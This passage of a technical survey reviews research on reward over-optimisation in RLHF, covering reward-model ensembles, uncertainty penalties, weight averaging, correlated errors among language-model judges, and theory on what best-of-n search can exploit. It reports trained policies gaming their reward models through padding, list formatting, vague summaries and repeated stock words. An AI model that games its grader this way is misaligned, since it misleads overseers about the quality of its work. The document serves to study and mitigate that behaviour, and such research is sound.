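M is the matrix that sums up the embeddings in the training data, and b sets the size of the region. The adversary has to use the same w for every response. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of some reference responses, such as good human answers. The policy's estimated advantage over the references is ŵ · g, and the lowest value the adversary can give it is

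ŵ · g − b√(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

The policy trains to maximise this value minus the usual KL penalty. The value has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic value, with the reference responses replacing their vector v.

Suppose half of the policy's responses have one unit more of some untested feature than the references, and the other half one unit less. Penalising each response separately would penalise both halves. In AdvPO the differences cancel in g, so this feature adds no penalty. This is correct for the average reward, because any weight that overrates the first half underrates the second by the same amount. Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove in general that their objective is less conservative than penalising each response separately.

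In the simulation, the gold model had 13 billion parameters and the policy and proxy had 7 billion each. On both dialogues and Reddit summaries, the gold score under ordinary PPO eventually began to fall while the proxy score kept climbing. Under AdvPO, the gold score stayed high and the policy stayed closer to its starting model. The results are presented as training curves, with no summary number for the size of the improvement.

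The researchers also scored the responses from ordinary PPO every ten steps to see whether uncertainty rose along with the proxy's overestimate. Uncertainty from the formula based on M rose with the overestimate on both tasks. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked it less reliably, especially on summaries, and adding two more models did not help. Some of the difference may arise because the comparison matches total size, which made each ensemble member a weaker reward model than the single 7-billion-parameter one.

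In a separate experiment, Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained the reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the results. A per-response penalty with the same uncertainty formula beat plain PPO by 50% to 30% on summaries and by 33.5% to 27% on dialogues; the rest were ties. AdvPO beat plain PPO by 75% to 18% on summaries, but much of that lead came from the high-quality reference summaries it used. When PPO used the same references, AdvPO won by only 55% to 39%. AdvPO without references lost to the full method by 17% to 74%.

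### Averaging weights instead of scores

Weight averaging combines an ensemble's members into one network by averaging their parameters, so only one network has to be run. Ramé and colleagues proposed the best-known version, WARM (weight-averaged reward models), in 2024. If the members started from the same network and their weights have stayed close to it, the score changes almost linearly with the weights. The averaged network then gives nearly the average of the members' scores, so WARM approximates the mean rule. But it leaves no separate scores to compare, so a developer who wants an uncertainty penalty has to estimate the uncertainty another way.

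According to the Gemma 3 technical report, Google used weight-averaged reward models as one source of reward in the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models released in 2025.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared WARM and the three ensemble rules with a related method of their own. They copy some layers of a network several times, train the copies (called experts) together as one reward model, and then merge them by a weighted average. The merged model scores a batch as fast as an ordinary reward model, whereas an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long. The policies and reward models had 1.1 billion parameters, and the gold model had 13 billion. The merged model generally reached higher gold scores during training than WARM or any of the ensembles, provided that at least four experts had been active for each word in addition to one that was always active. Its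 gold score still fell after its peak, so merging did not prevent over-optimisation.

Fu and Xue then had GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, compare the final policies' answers. The version with four active experts lost to the plain mean, winning 11.8% of comparisons and losing 17.1%, but it beat the variance rule by 16.5% to 9.6% and the minimum by 27.0% to 9.6%. The version with six active experts beat all three, with its narrowest lead over the mean. This evidence about the ensembles is indirect and comes from one small judge, but it suggests that the mean did better than either pessimistic rule, contrary to what Coste and colleagues found in reinforcement learning. One difference is that Fu and Xue's proxies learned from human labels rather than labels from a gold model.

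### Penalising text outside the data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a response's familiarity directly instead of inferring it from disagreement. The paper's reward model keeps the original language-model head alongside its reward head. The language-model head learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the reward model's training responses. A token is unsupported if this head gives it zero probability after the preceding text, and a response is unsupported if it contains any such token. A neural network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the definition needs a cut-off.

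During reinforcement learning, the method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible long-run value. It lowers the value of a supported token only to account for the risk that unsupported tokens may follow. This resembles MOReL's HALT state for unknown actions, applied to tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. An ensemble penalty doesn't separate supported tokens from unsupported ones, and it also lowers the scores of familiar responses when the ensemble's members disagree about them.

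To check that support matters, they collected responses from throughout training and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better in 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones; guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the policy had optimised against the proxy.

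The main experiment used a policy with 7 billion parameters, a gold model with 8 billion, and proxies with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion. Under the new method, the gold score rose throughout training with every proxy. Policies trained against ensembles of four reward models still over-optimised, whether the ensemble used the minimum or the variance rule. Dai and colleagues attribute this to ensemble members overrating the same unfamiliar responses, a problem Eisenstein and colleagues had already reported. A KL penalty also failed to prevent over-optimisation, even at smaller distances from the starting model than the new method reached safely.

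Relying on support can also cause errors. A fluent falsehood can consist entirely of likely tokens, and the method would then leave its inflated score unchanged. The method might also give the lowest value to an excellent answer that contains one unusual word. Dai and colleagues note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response at all.

### A toy test of discounting

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) uses small grid worlds, where the true reward is part of the program. The agent has to reach a goal worth 10 points. Trap squares along the way appear to be worth 4 points, but the true reward penalises them. The method divides an action's estimated value by 1 + 2U instead of subtracting a penalty. U is the average of two standard deviations, one across five value estimates and the other across three simulated annotators.

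On the largest grid, the agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for ordinary deep Q-learning. On a smaller grid, measuring both uncertainties without acting on them reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5 per run. Trap visits fell to 9 per run with discounting by the annotators' disagreement alone, to 4 with discounting by the disagreement among value estimates alone, and to about zero with both.

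The experiment makes the problem easy, because one of the annotators is programmed to be five times as noisy on traps as elsewhere. It therefore assumes that uncertainty marks the bad squares and tests what happens when it does. There are also signs that the agent learned little besides avoidance. Its true return on the smaller grid was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps with a penalty of 0.1 per step. However, its observed return of 9.1 suggests that it reached the goal. Singha gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, but they differ by 13.1.

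Singha also tested simulated walking robots and counted returns of about 350 as exploitation because a reference walker scored about 110. Well-trained agents commonly score in the thousands on that task, so the robots that scored 350 may only have begun to walk better.

Division would be a risky rule for a reward model because it lowers positive scores but raises negative ones towards zero. With U = 1, a response that scores −3 would rise to −1, so uncertainty would make a bad response look better. Since the zero point of Bradley-Terry rewards is arbitrary, about half of them may well be negative.

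### How the simulations can flatter the penalty

Coste and colleagues could see the true reward while choosing settings, which a developer with real users cannot. They used λ = 0.5 in best-of-n because it performed best, and in their main reinforcement-learning comparison they gave each method the KL coefficient with the best final gold score. Picking the best of several settings and reporting its score on the same measure exaggerates how well it would do elsewhere, and the variance rule has one more setting to pick than the other methods. The exaggeration is probably small here, because the minimum rule has no λ and worked about as well, and most reasonable values of λ gave similar results. Reusing a value of λ with another reward model is harder, since the right value depends on the scale of the scores.

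A more serious concern is that the label noise in these experiments was random, whereas human mistakes are often systematic. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the better response is still labelled "preferred" 75% of the time, and with enough data a reward model can recover the right ranking. But suppose a quarter of the pairs set a confident false answer against a hedged correct one, and all the wrong labels fall on those pairs. Every member of the ensemble then learns to prefer the confident falsehood, and more data of the same kind strengthens that preference. Random flips made the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles disagree more from the start of training. The penalty depends on that disagreement, and their largest gains came from the noisy data.

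The use of a gold model may be the part of the setup that most favours the penalty, because it leaves out many of the shared errors that a penalty cannot detect. The gold model's scores define what is good, so a bias that the proxies inherit from its labels does not count as an error. Mistakes that come from too little data or an unlucky seed do count, and the ensemble members are more likely to disagree on those. One sample answer printed by Coste and colleagues, from a policy trained with the variance rule, places Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of Seattle, when it is about 14 miles south of the city centre. If the gold model does not penalise this mistake, the experiment cannot register it.

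A gold model can also misjudge the strange responses that optimisation produces, since they may be as unfamiliar to it as to the proxies. The risk is greatest when the gold model and the proxies were trained on the same data, as in Fu and Xue's experiment. If the annotators there favoured long answers regardless of content, both kinds of model would probably score long answers highly too. The gold score would then keep rising as the policy padded its answers, and the results would not show the over-optimisation.

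## Experiments with human preference data

Shortly after Coste and colleagues published their simulations, Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human labels. They also varied the pretraining of the ensemble members, which Gleave and Irving had suggested but not tried.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein's team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text that each learned from. For each of three tasks, the team then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size per task.

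Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing an assistant's next reply in a dialogue, used human comparisons. The third was summarising news articles without contradicting them. Its reward models learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, so they scored single summaries and needed no comparisons.

Every ensemble had five members. In some ensembles, the members shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, as in Coste and colleagues' work, while in others each member was pretrained separately. The policies were a 770-million-parameter T5 for summaries and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for dialogue. The researchers optimised them by best-of-n, with up to 64 summaries or 32 replies, and by reinforcement learning with a range of KL penalties.

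Two models judged the results, without human raters. The main judge was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. On held-out summaries, it agreed with the human labels 79.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the average 3-billion-parameter reward model. On dialogue, its advantage was small, 71.5% to 69.2%. The second judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model not fine-tuned on these preferences. It compared each trained policy's response with the starting policy's, in both orders, and the majority of its judgements decided the winner.

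### Equal accuracy, different choices

Machine learning researchers call a training process underspecified if it produces models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The training of these reward models was underspecified in this sense. On the two tasks with human comparisons, the standard deviation of accuracy among the 25 models of any one size was at most 0.8 percentage points. But when two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 26% if they didn't. Random picks would match 1.6% of the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 64 summaries may be about equally good.

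On average, a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored its top choice of 64 summaries 2.21 points above a typical summary. Models with the same pretraining put the improvement at 1.96 points, and models with different pretraining put it at 1.68. Scores from models that shared pretraining therefore revealed only about half of the overestimate found using models with different pretraining. The gap between the two groups did not disappear as model size increased.

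Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement between the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues had the models rank samples from the policy every 2,000 steps, and the correlation between their rankings fell during training. It fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak. Throughout training, it was lower between models with different pretraining than between models with the same pretraining, which supports Gleave and Irving's conjecture that shared pretraining makes ensemble members too similar.

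### Averaging helped more than pessimism

The table gives the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the best-of-n response above the starting policy's response, using 3-billion-parameter reward models.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Varied pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
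| Varied pretraining, mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Varied pretraining, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Varied pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

On summaries, averaging five reward models with shared pretraining added 2.0 points, and varying the pretraining added another 2.7. Subtracting the standard deviation then lowered the result by 0.5. On dialogue, the three changes were +2.6, +1.1 and −1.9. Taking the minimum score did worst overall, though the differences between rules were small. The cautious rules slightly beat the mean only on summaries with small reward models, where the individual models' scores may have been noisier.

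Best-of-64 is mild optimisation, at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence, so it gives a penalty little over-optimisation to prevent. Reinforcement learning went much further. These are T5-XXL's average scores for dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models, with the KL penalty weakening from left to right:

| Reward | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
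| Shared pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Shared pretraining, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Varied pretraining, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Varied pretraining, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every row ends in over-optimisation, but the ensembles with varied pretraining lose much less. The uncertainty penalty helps the shared-pretraining ensemble a little under the weaker KL penalties and hurts the varied-pretraining ensemble in all three columns. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and a still weaker KL penalty, the penalised ensemble with varied pretraining scored slightly higher than the plain mean (2.69 against 2.65). Varied pretraining seems to have reduced the losses consistently, while the uncertainty penalty had no consistent effect.

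When the ensemble members had different pretraining, T5-XXL's score fell under a weak KL penalty only with the smallest reward models. Over-optimisation happened more often with single reward models and with many of the ensembles that shared pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 to judge only the policies trained with the largest reward models. By its judgements, ensembles again did better than single reward models in best-of-n on both tasks. Varied pretraining had a significant advantage on summaries but not on dialogue. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgements showed more over-optimisation than T5-XXL's scores, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting model. They concluded that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overrate the policy.

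### Habits that survived the ensemble

Reinforcement learning greatly exaggerated five habits in the generated text, even when the reward came from an ensemble of reward models that had been pretrained differently.

| Task | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | The share of replies in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
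| Reddit summaries | The longest passage copied from the post doubled |
| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
| News summaries | Fewer summaries contained numbers |

The policies learned to write short, vague news summaries because these contain fewer claims that could contradict the article, and so can earn high factuality scores. Every reward model rewarded such summaries, and ensembles of either kind were only slightly better than single models on this task.

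The preference data may partly explain the longer Reddit summaries. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and annotators also slightly favoured copying. Preferred and rejected summaries were both far shorter than the trained policies' summaries, so the reward models may have extrapolated the trend, as in Gao and colleagues' example of ever-longer answers. Pretraining the ensemble members differently does not prevent this, because they all learn the trend from the same comparisons. Lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies.

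Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to extrapolation. The policy moves into regions far from the preference data, where the ensemble members make the same error and their agreement looks like certainty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later formalised the same effect, in which averaging removes independent errors but leaves the shared bias.

The evidence against a penalty is less direct than that against averaging, because the researchers tracked these habits in policies trained on the ensemble's mean score. Policies trained on each member separately developed the same habits with length and missing numbers, so there was probably little disagreement to penalise. But only three of the five dialogue reward models raised the share of lists to about 50%. The other two may have valued lists less, in which case a strong enough penalty might have restrained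 that habit.

### Why the simulations looked better

Coste and colleagues found that the minimum or variance rule, with a small KL penalty, could eliminate over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues later reached a more negative conclusion. Several differences in design could explain the disagreement, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

The most obvious difference is in the labels. Coste and colleagues' label noise was random, while human labels also contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer responses, that every ensemble member can learn.

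The two teams also measured different things. Unlike a gold score, counts of lists and copied passages can reveal a bad habit even if the judge rewards it.

The training runs also differed. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score and KL divergence over the course of each run. Eisenstein's team instead trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL coefficient, because a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence. Less thorough optimisation would expose fewer of the grader's errors. With best-of-n, however, Coste and colleagues optimised harder, using up to 12,500 responses, compared with at most 64 for Eisenstein's team.

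### Later ensembles trained on human labels

In later comparisons, ensembles usually beat a single reward model, but the best rule differs from one comparison to another. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's human comparisons of assistant replies. GPT-4 compared each policy with one trained on InfoRM, the paper's own reward model, which is designed to discard information irrelevant to preferences. The table shows InfoRM's wins minus losses against each policy on helpfulness prompts, so a smaller number means a stronger opponent.

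| Opponent's reward | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 44.6 | 20.4 | 66.9 | 57.7 |
| Ensemble mean | 33.9 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Ensemble minimum | 26.3 | 14.5 | 39.5 | 28.6 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | 33.1 | 17.1 | 30.1 | 25.3 |

Of the three ensemble rules, the minimum did best with the two Llama models and worst with the other two. The variance rule was never the best. A developer could not have chosen the right rule from results on a different base model. On harmlessness prompts, with all four base models, a single reward model with a KL penalty did better against InfoRM than any of the ensembles did. On helpfulness prompts, it did worse than all of them. In Fu and Xue's earlier comparison, which also used human labels, the plain mean did better than both pessimistic rules.

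Disagreement between reward models can also fail to rise at all on unfamiliar text. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* tests five 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on four public preference data sets. Their average disagreement was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. A penalty based on it would hardly distinguish chat, the familiar domain, from the unfamiliar ones.

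Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report a more favourable result in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and strengthened the KL penalty on responses where the models' scores varied more. They then trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO. The true reward varied less between runs with their method, which reduced the risk of a poor run. However, they used another reward model to measure the true reward, and the policy in the ensemble experiment was GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. They also found that the ten models' scores for a single response differed widely, but some of that difference may arise only because Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores.

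### Members from different model families

Pretraining five language models just to build an ensemble is too expensive for most developers. It also adds only modest diversity, since the five T5 models shared an architecture and a source of text. Starting from several existing model families is cheaper and should make the ensemble members differ more.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that such differences can persist through fine-tuning. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. It took roughly 100,000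 comparisons to largely close the gap between Llama and Gemma on words like these, and Qwen still differed from both.

Ensemble members from different model families will disagree where the preference data provide little information, and an uncertainty penalty relies on that disagreement. But more preference data make the members more alike, and if the data are biased, the members are likely to converge on the bias too. The experiments used one-word answers, so they don't show how much families differ on the long responses that policies generate.

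One training experiment did combine evaluators from different model families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy to solve school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but it still kept rising after the policy's accuracy had begun to fall. The experiment used a plain average, so it did not test whether penalising disagreement between evaluators would have helped.

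### Correcting one habit at a time

If developers know which features a reward model scores too highly, they could try to penalise those features directly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. The responses became shorter but also expressed more confidence, and the policy's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the optimisation pressure had moved from length to another feature that the reward model favoured.

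Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits has a similar limit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy against single reward models. In clinical counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". They then added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the counselling habits to the 30,000 already in the training data. The new reward model's test accuracy was almost unchanged, at 78.6%, and the policy over-optimised it too, mostly through new habits.

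This shows that over-optimisation against human preferences is not confined to the small models of 2023. It also suggests that some errors differ between reward models trained on overlapping data, so an ensemble might detect them. However, Baldo and colleagues did not test an ensemble, and the second model's training had specifically targeted the first model's errors.

### What the automatic judges leave uncertain

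Some of the 90% win rate on summaries could reflect a bias towards length that T5-XXL shares with the reward models it judged. PaLM 2 was not trained on the same comparisons, but language-model judges have their own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges preferred structured responses, such as lists, in 89.5% of its tests and verbose ones in 60.1%. Across all the biases it examined, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's 39.4% of the time. A judge with these biases could give a policy credit for the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues count as a failure.

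Automatic judges can still correctly identify which policy is better overall. In a small blinded check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority vote of four language-model judges favoured a trained policy over its starting model on 63.3% of prompts and the starting model on 13.3%. The human majority favoured the trained policy by 50.7% to 8.7% and judged many more prompts to be ties. The gap between these two policies is far larger than the few percentage points that separate one ensemble rule from another, so the check provides little evidence about whether automatic judges can rank the rules correctly.

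It is also unclear how much harm the surviving habits do. Writing half of all replies as lists is plainly a distortion, but many of those lists may be good answers, and some readers may prefer a longer summary. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how far the outputs had moved from the preference data, but did not ask people which changes made the outputs worse.

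## Theory: why agreement among graders cannot rule out a shared error

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models gave high scores to some of the same flaws in responses, and their agreement made the inflated scores look reliable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no method can detect such a shared error from the graders' scores alone. They also work out how much of the error a search for high scores can exploit.

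### Shared and individual error

Suppose J graders score responses to one prompt on a common scale. Grader j's score for response y is

rⱼ(y) = q(y) + c(y) + uⱼ(y)

Here q is the true reward, c is the error that all the graders share, and uⱼ is grader j's individual error. Assume that the errors average zero over the responses and that c and the uⱼ vary independently of one another. Averaging the scores gives

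average score = q + c + average of the uⱼ

The shared error survives in full. The variance of the average's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and adding graders shrinks only the second term. Disagreement depends on how far each score lies from the average:

rⱼ − average score = uⱼ − average of the uⱼ

Both q and c cancel, so the expected variance of the scores within the ensemble is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on the shared error.

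If five graders have a shared error of variance 1 and individual errors of variance 0.1, the variance of their scores is 0.08 on average, and the variance of their average's error is 1.02. Five graders with no shared error and individual errors of variance 1 look less certain because they disagree ten times as much (0.8), but their average is more accurate, with an error variance of only 0.2.

An uncertainty penalty helps only if graders tend to disagree more on responses whose average score is inflated. This happens when one grader occasionally overrates a response by a lot, as with response B in the earlier example. If individual errors instead follow the same normal distribution for every response, the spread of the scores is statistically independent of their average, and subtracting it only adds noise to the ranking. A penalty can also reduce a shared error if the graders disagree most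 on the responses where that error is largest, but one can't tell from the scores whether they do.

### The identification limit

The proof takes a few lines. Let h(y) be any function that averages zero over the responses. Suppose that the true reward is q + h instead of q, and that the shared error is c − h instead of c. Each grader's score is then

(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ = rⱼ

Every score is the same as before, so anything computed from the scores is also the same, including their mean, minimum, spread and correlations. No such statistic can distinguish the two cases, however many graders and responses there are. Response C in the earlier example had five scores close to 3.0 and a true reward of 0.2. A true reward of 3.0 with no shared error would have produced the same five scores.

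Getting past this limit requires either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave. CARE, the method in *From Many Voices to One*, relies on an assumption. It treats true quality and confounders such as response length as separate hidden factors behind the judges' scores, and separates them by the pattern of dependence each is expected to produce among those scores. If a confounder affects the scores in the way quality is expected to, CARE could confuse the two.

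### How many graders an ensemble is worth

Suppose each grader's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two graders' errors is ρ. In the decomposition above, ρ is the shared part of the variance, Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(u)). The variance of the average's error is then σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. With independent errors it would be σ²/J, so the ensemble is worth only

effective number of graders = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

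With ρ = 0.5, five graders are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, ten to 1.82 and a hundred to 1.98. As more graders are added, the effective number approaches but never reaches 1/ρ, which is 2 for ρ = 0.5 and 10 for ρ = 0.1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges and means that any number of equally correlated judges would be worth at most about 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with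 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94%.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Some of this correlation could come from ambiguous items, where the majority label is debatable and all the judges count as wrong together. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It was 1.99 on response pairs from RewardBench, where the task is much closer to what reward models do. Choosing judges from different developers did not help. Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

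Stronger models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but these plausible errors still matter for an ensemble because all its members can make them.

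*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automatic judge. The language-model judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and moving to each vendor's higher tier did not remove the correlation. The paper suggests several causes, including overly literal reading and shared training, but its data can't show which are responsible.

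### What a search can exploit

Suppose a developer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let z be the error of the average and v its variance, and assume that the tails of z are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. For any t > 0,

e^(t · E[max z]) ≤ E[e^(t · max z)] ≤ sum over the K responses of E[e^(tz)] ≤ K · e^(t²v/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v). Since the chosen response's error can't exceed the largest error among the K,

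expected overestimate of the chosen response ≤ √(2v log K)

With five graders, ρ = 0.5 and errors of variance 1, v is 0.6. For K = 64 the bound is about 2.2, compared with 2.9 for a single grader. With infinitely many graders it would be 2.0.

Because v equals σ² divided by the effective number of graders, the ensemble's bound at K^(effective number) responses equals a single grader's bound at K. The five graders therefore reach a bound of 2.9 at 64^(5/3), or 1,024, responses, 16 times as many as the 64 at which a single grader reaches it. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this number above 64², or 4,096.

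The typical overestimate is smaller than this upper bound. If true reward also has variance 1, and true reward and the errors are independent of each other and normally distributed, Arbuzov's formula from the first section gives an overestimate of 1.7 for one grader and 1.1 for the five. The chosen response's true reward rises only from 1.7 to 1.9. Ensembling can therefore reduce score inflation much more than it improves the responses.

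Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and stay light-tailed given the search history. Training a policy can break this condition because it moves the policy towards responses that the graders overrate.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves a related result for policies trained with a KL penalty. Suppose a developer draws n graders independently from the same training process and finds the optimal policy for their average score. As n grows, that policy's true reward converges to the true reward of the policy that is optimal for the process's average grader. Adding graders therefore does not remove the average grader's errors.

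The gap between the two true rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the constant factor can be very large. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and the KL coefficient τ is 0.1, the worst-case constant is e²⁰/0.1, or about 5 billion. The paper does not test ensembles experimentally, so it does not show how large the constant is in practice.

### When errors have heavy tails

The factor √(log K) depends on very large errors being very rare. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider scores whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like e^(−t^θ). A normal distribution has θ = 2, and distributions with θ below 1 count as heavy-tailed. The largest of K such scores grows at most like (log K)^(1/θ). Going from 64 responses to 4,096 doubles log K, which multiplies this bound by 1.4 if θ is 2 and by 4 if θ is 0.5.

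*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how heavy-tailed errors also defeat the KL penalty. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t³. The starting model then produces errors above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses gains at least 1 point of average score, while its true reward hardly changes. This requires a KL divergence of about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁹), or 0.014 nats. With a threshold of a million instead of 1,000, the same gain requires only 0.00003 nats. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, producing errors above 1,000 once in 1,000 responses would require about 500 nats.

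Averaging several graders' scores leaves a heavy-tailed error heavy-tailed. When the average of five independent heavy-tailed errors is enormous, the cause is almost always one enormous error. If the probability of an error larger than t falls like 1/t³, averaging five graders makes enormous overestimates about 25 times rarer, but the largest error still grows with K at the same rate. Taking the minimum score works far better here, because the minimum is badly inflated only when all five graders badly overrate the same response. If each grader does so for one response in 1,000, independently of the others, all five do so for one response in 10¹⁵.

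Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more strongly penalises making a rare response much more common. This limits how far the score can rise for a given divergence, even with heavy tails, but does not guarantee that the true reward rises too.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety if their size depends on the quality of the answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) points out that wrong answers can win best-of-n despite a lower average score if their scores vary more. Suppose half of the answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. Correct answers are more common among scores above 2, and the two are equally common above 3. Above 5, wrong answers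 outnumber correct ones by more than 13 to 1. Best-of-n therefore helps when n is small but does harm when n is large. Disagreement among graders could expose the wrong answers if the extra variation comes from the graders' individual errors, but not if it comes from errors they share.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out how good the response chosen by best-of-n is as n grows, assuming that true quality has a maximum. If the error is independent of quality and normally distributed, the chosen response's quality approaches that maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, its quality eventually falls back to that of a random response. With normal errors that are largest on bad responses, the chosen response can end up worse than a random one. In one of their simulations, a grader that led to this worse-than-random result still ranked responses with 83% accuracy.

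It is unclear how common these conditions are in real graders. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found that one reward model's scores for a chat model's responses were roughly normally distributed. The paper therefore suggests that the over-optimisation Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on quality.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average, and all six were in code generation. With one reward model, correctness was highest when it chose between two responses and 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, a single random response was better than the one the model selected, however many it chose from.

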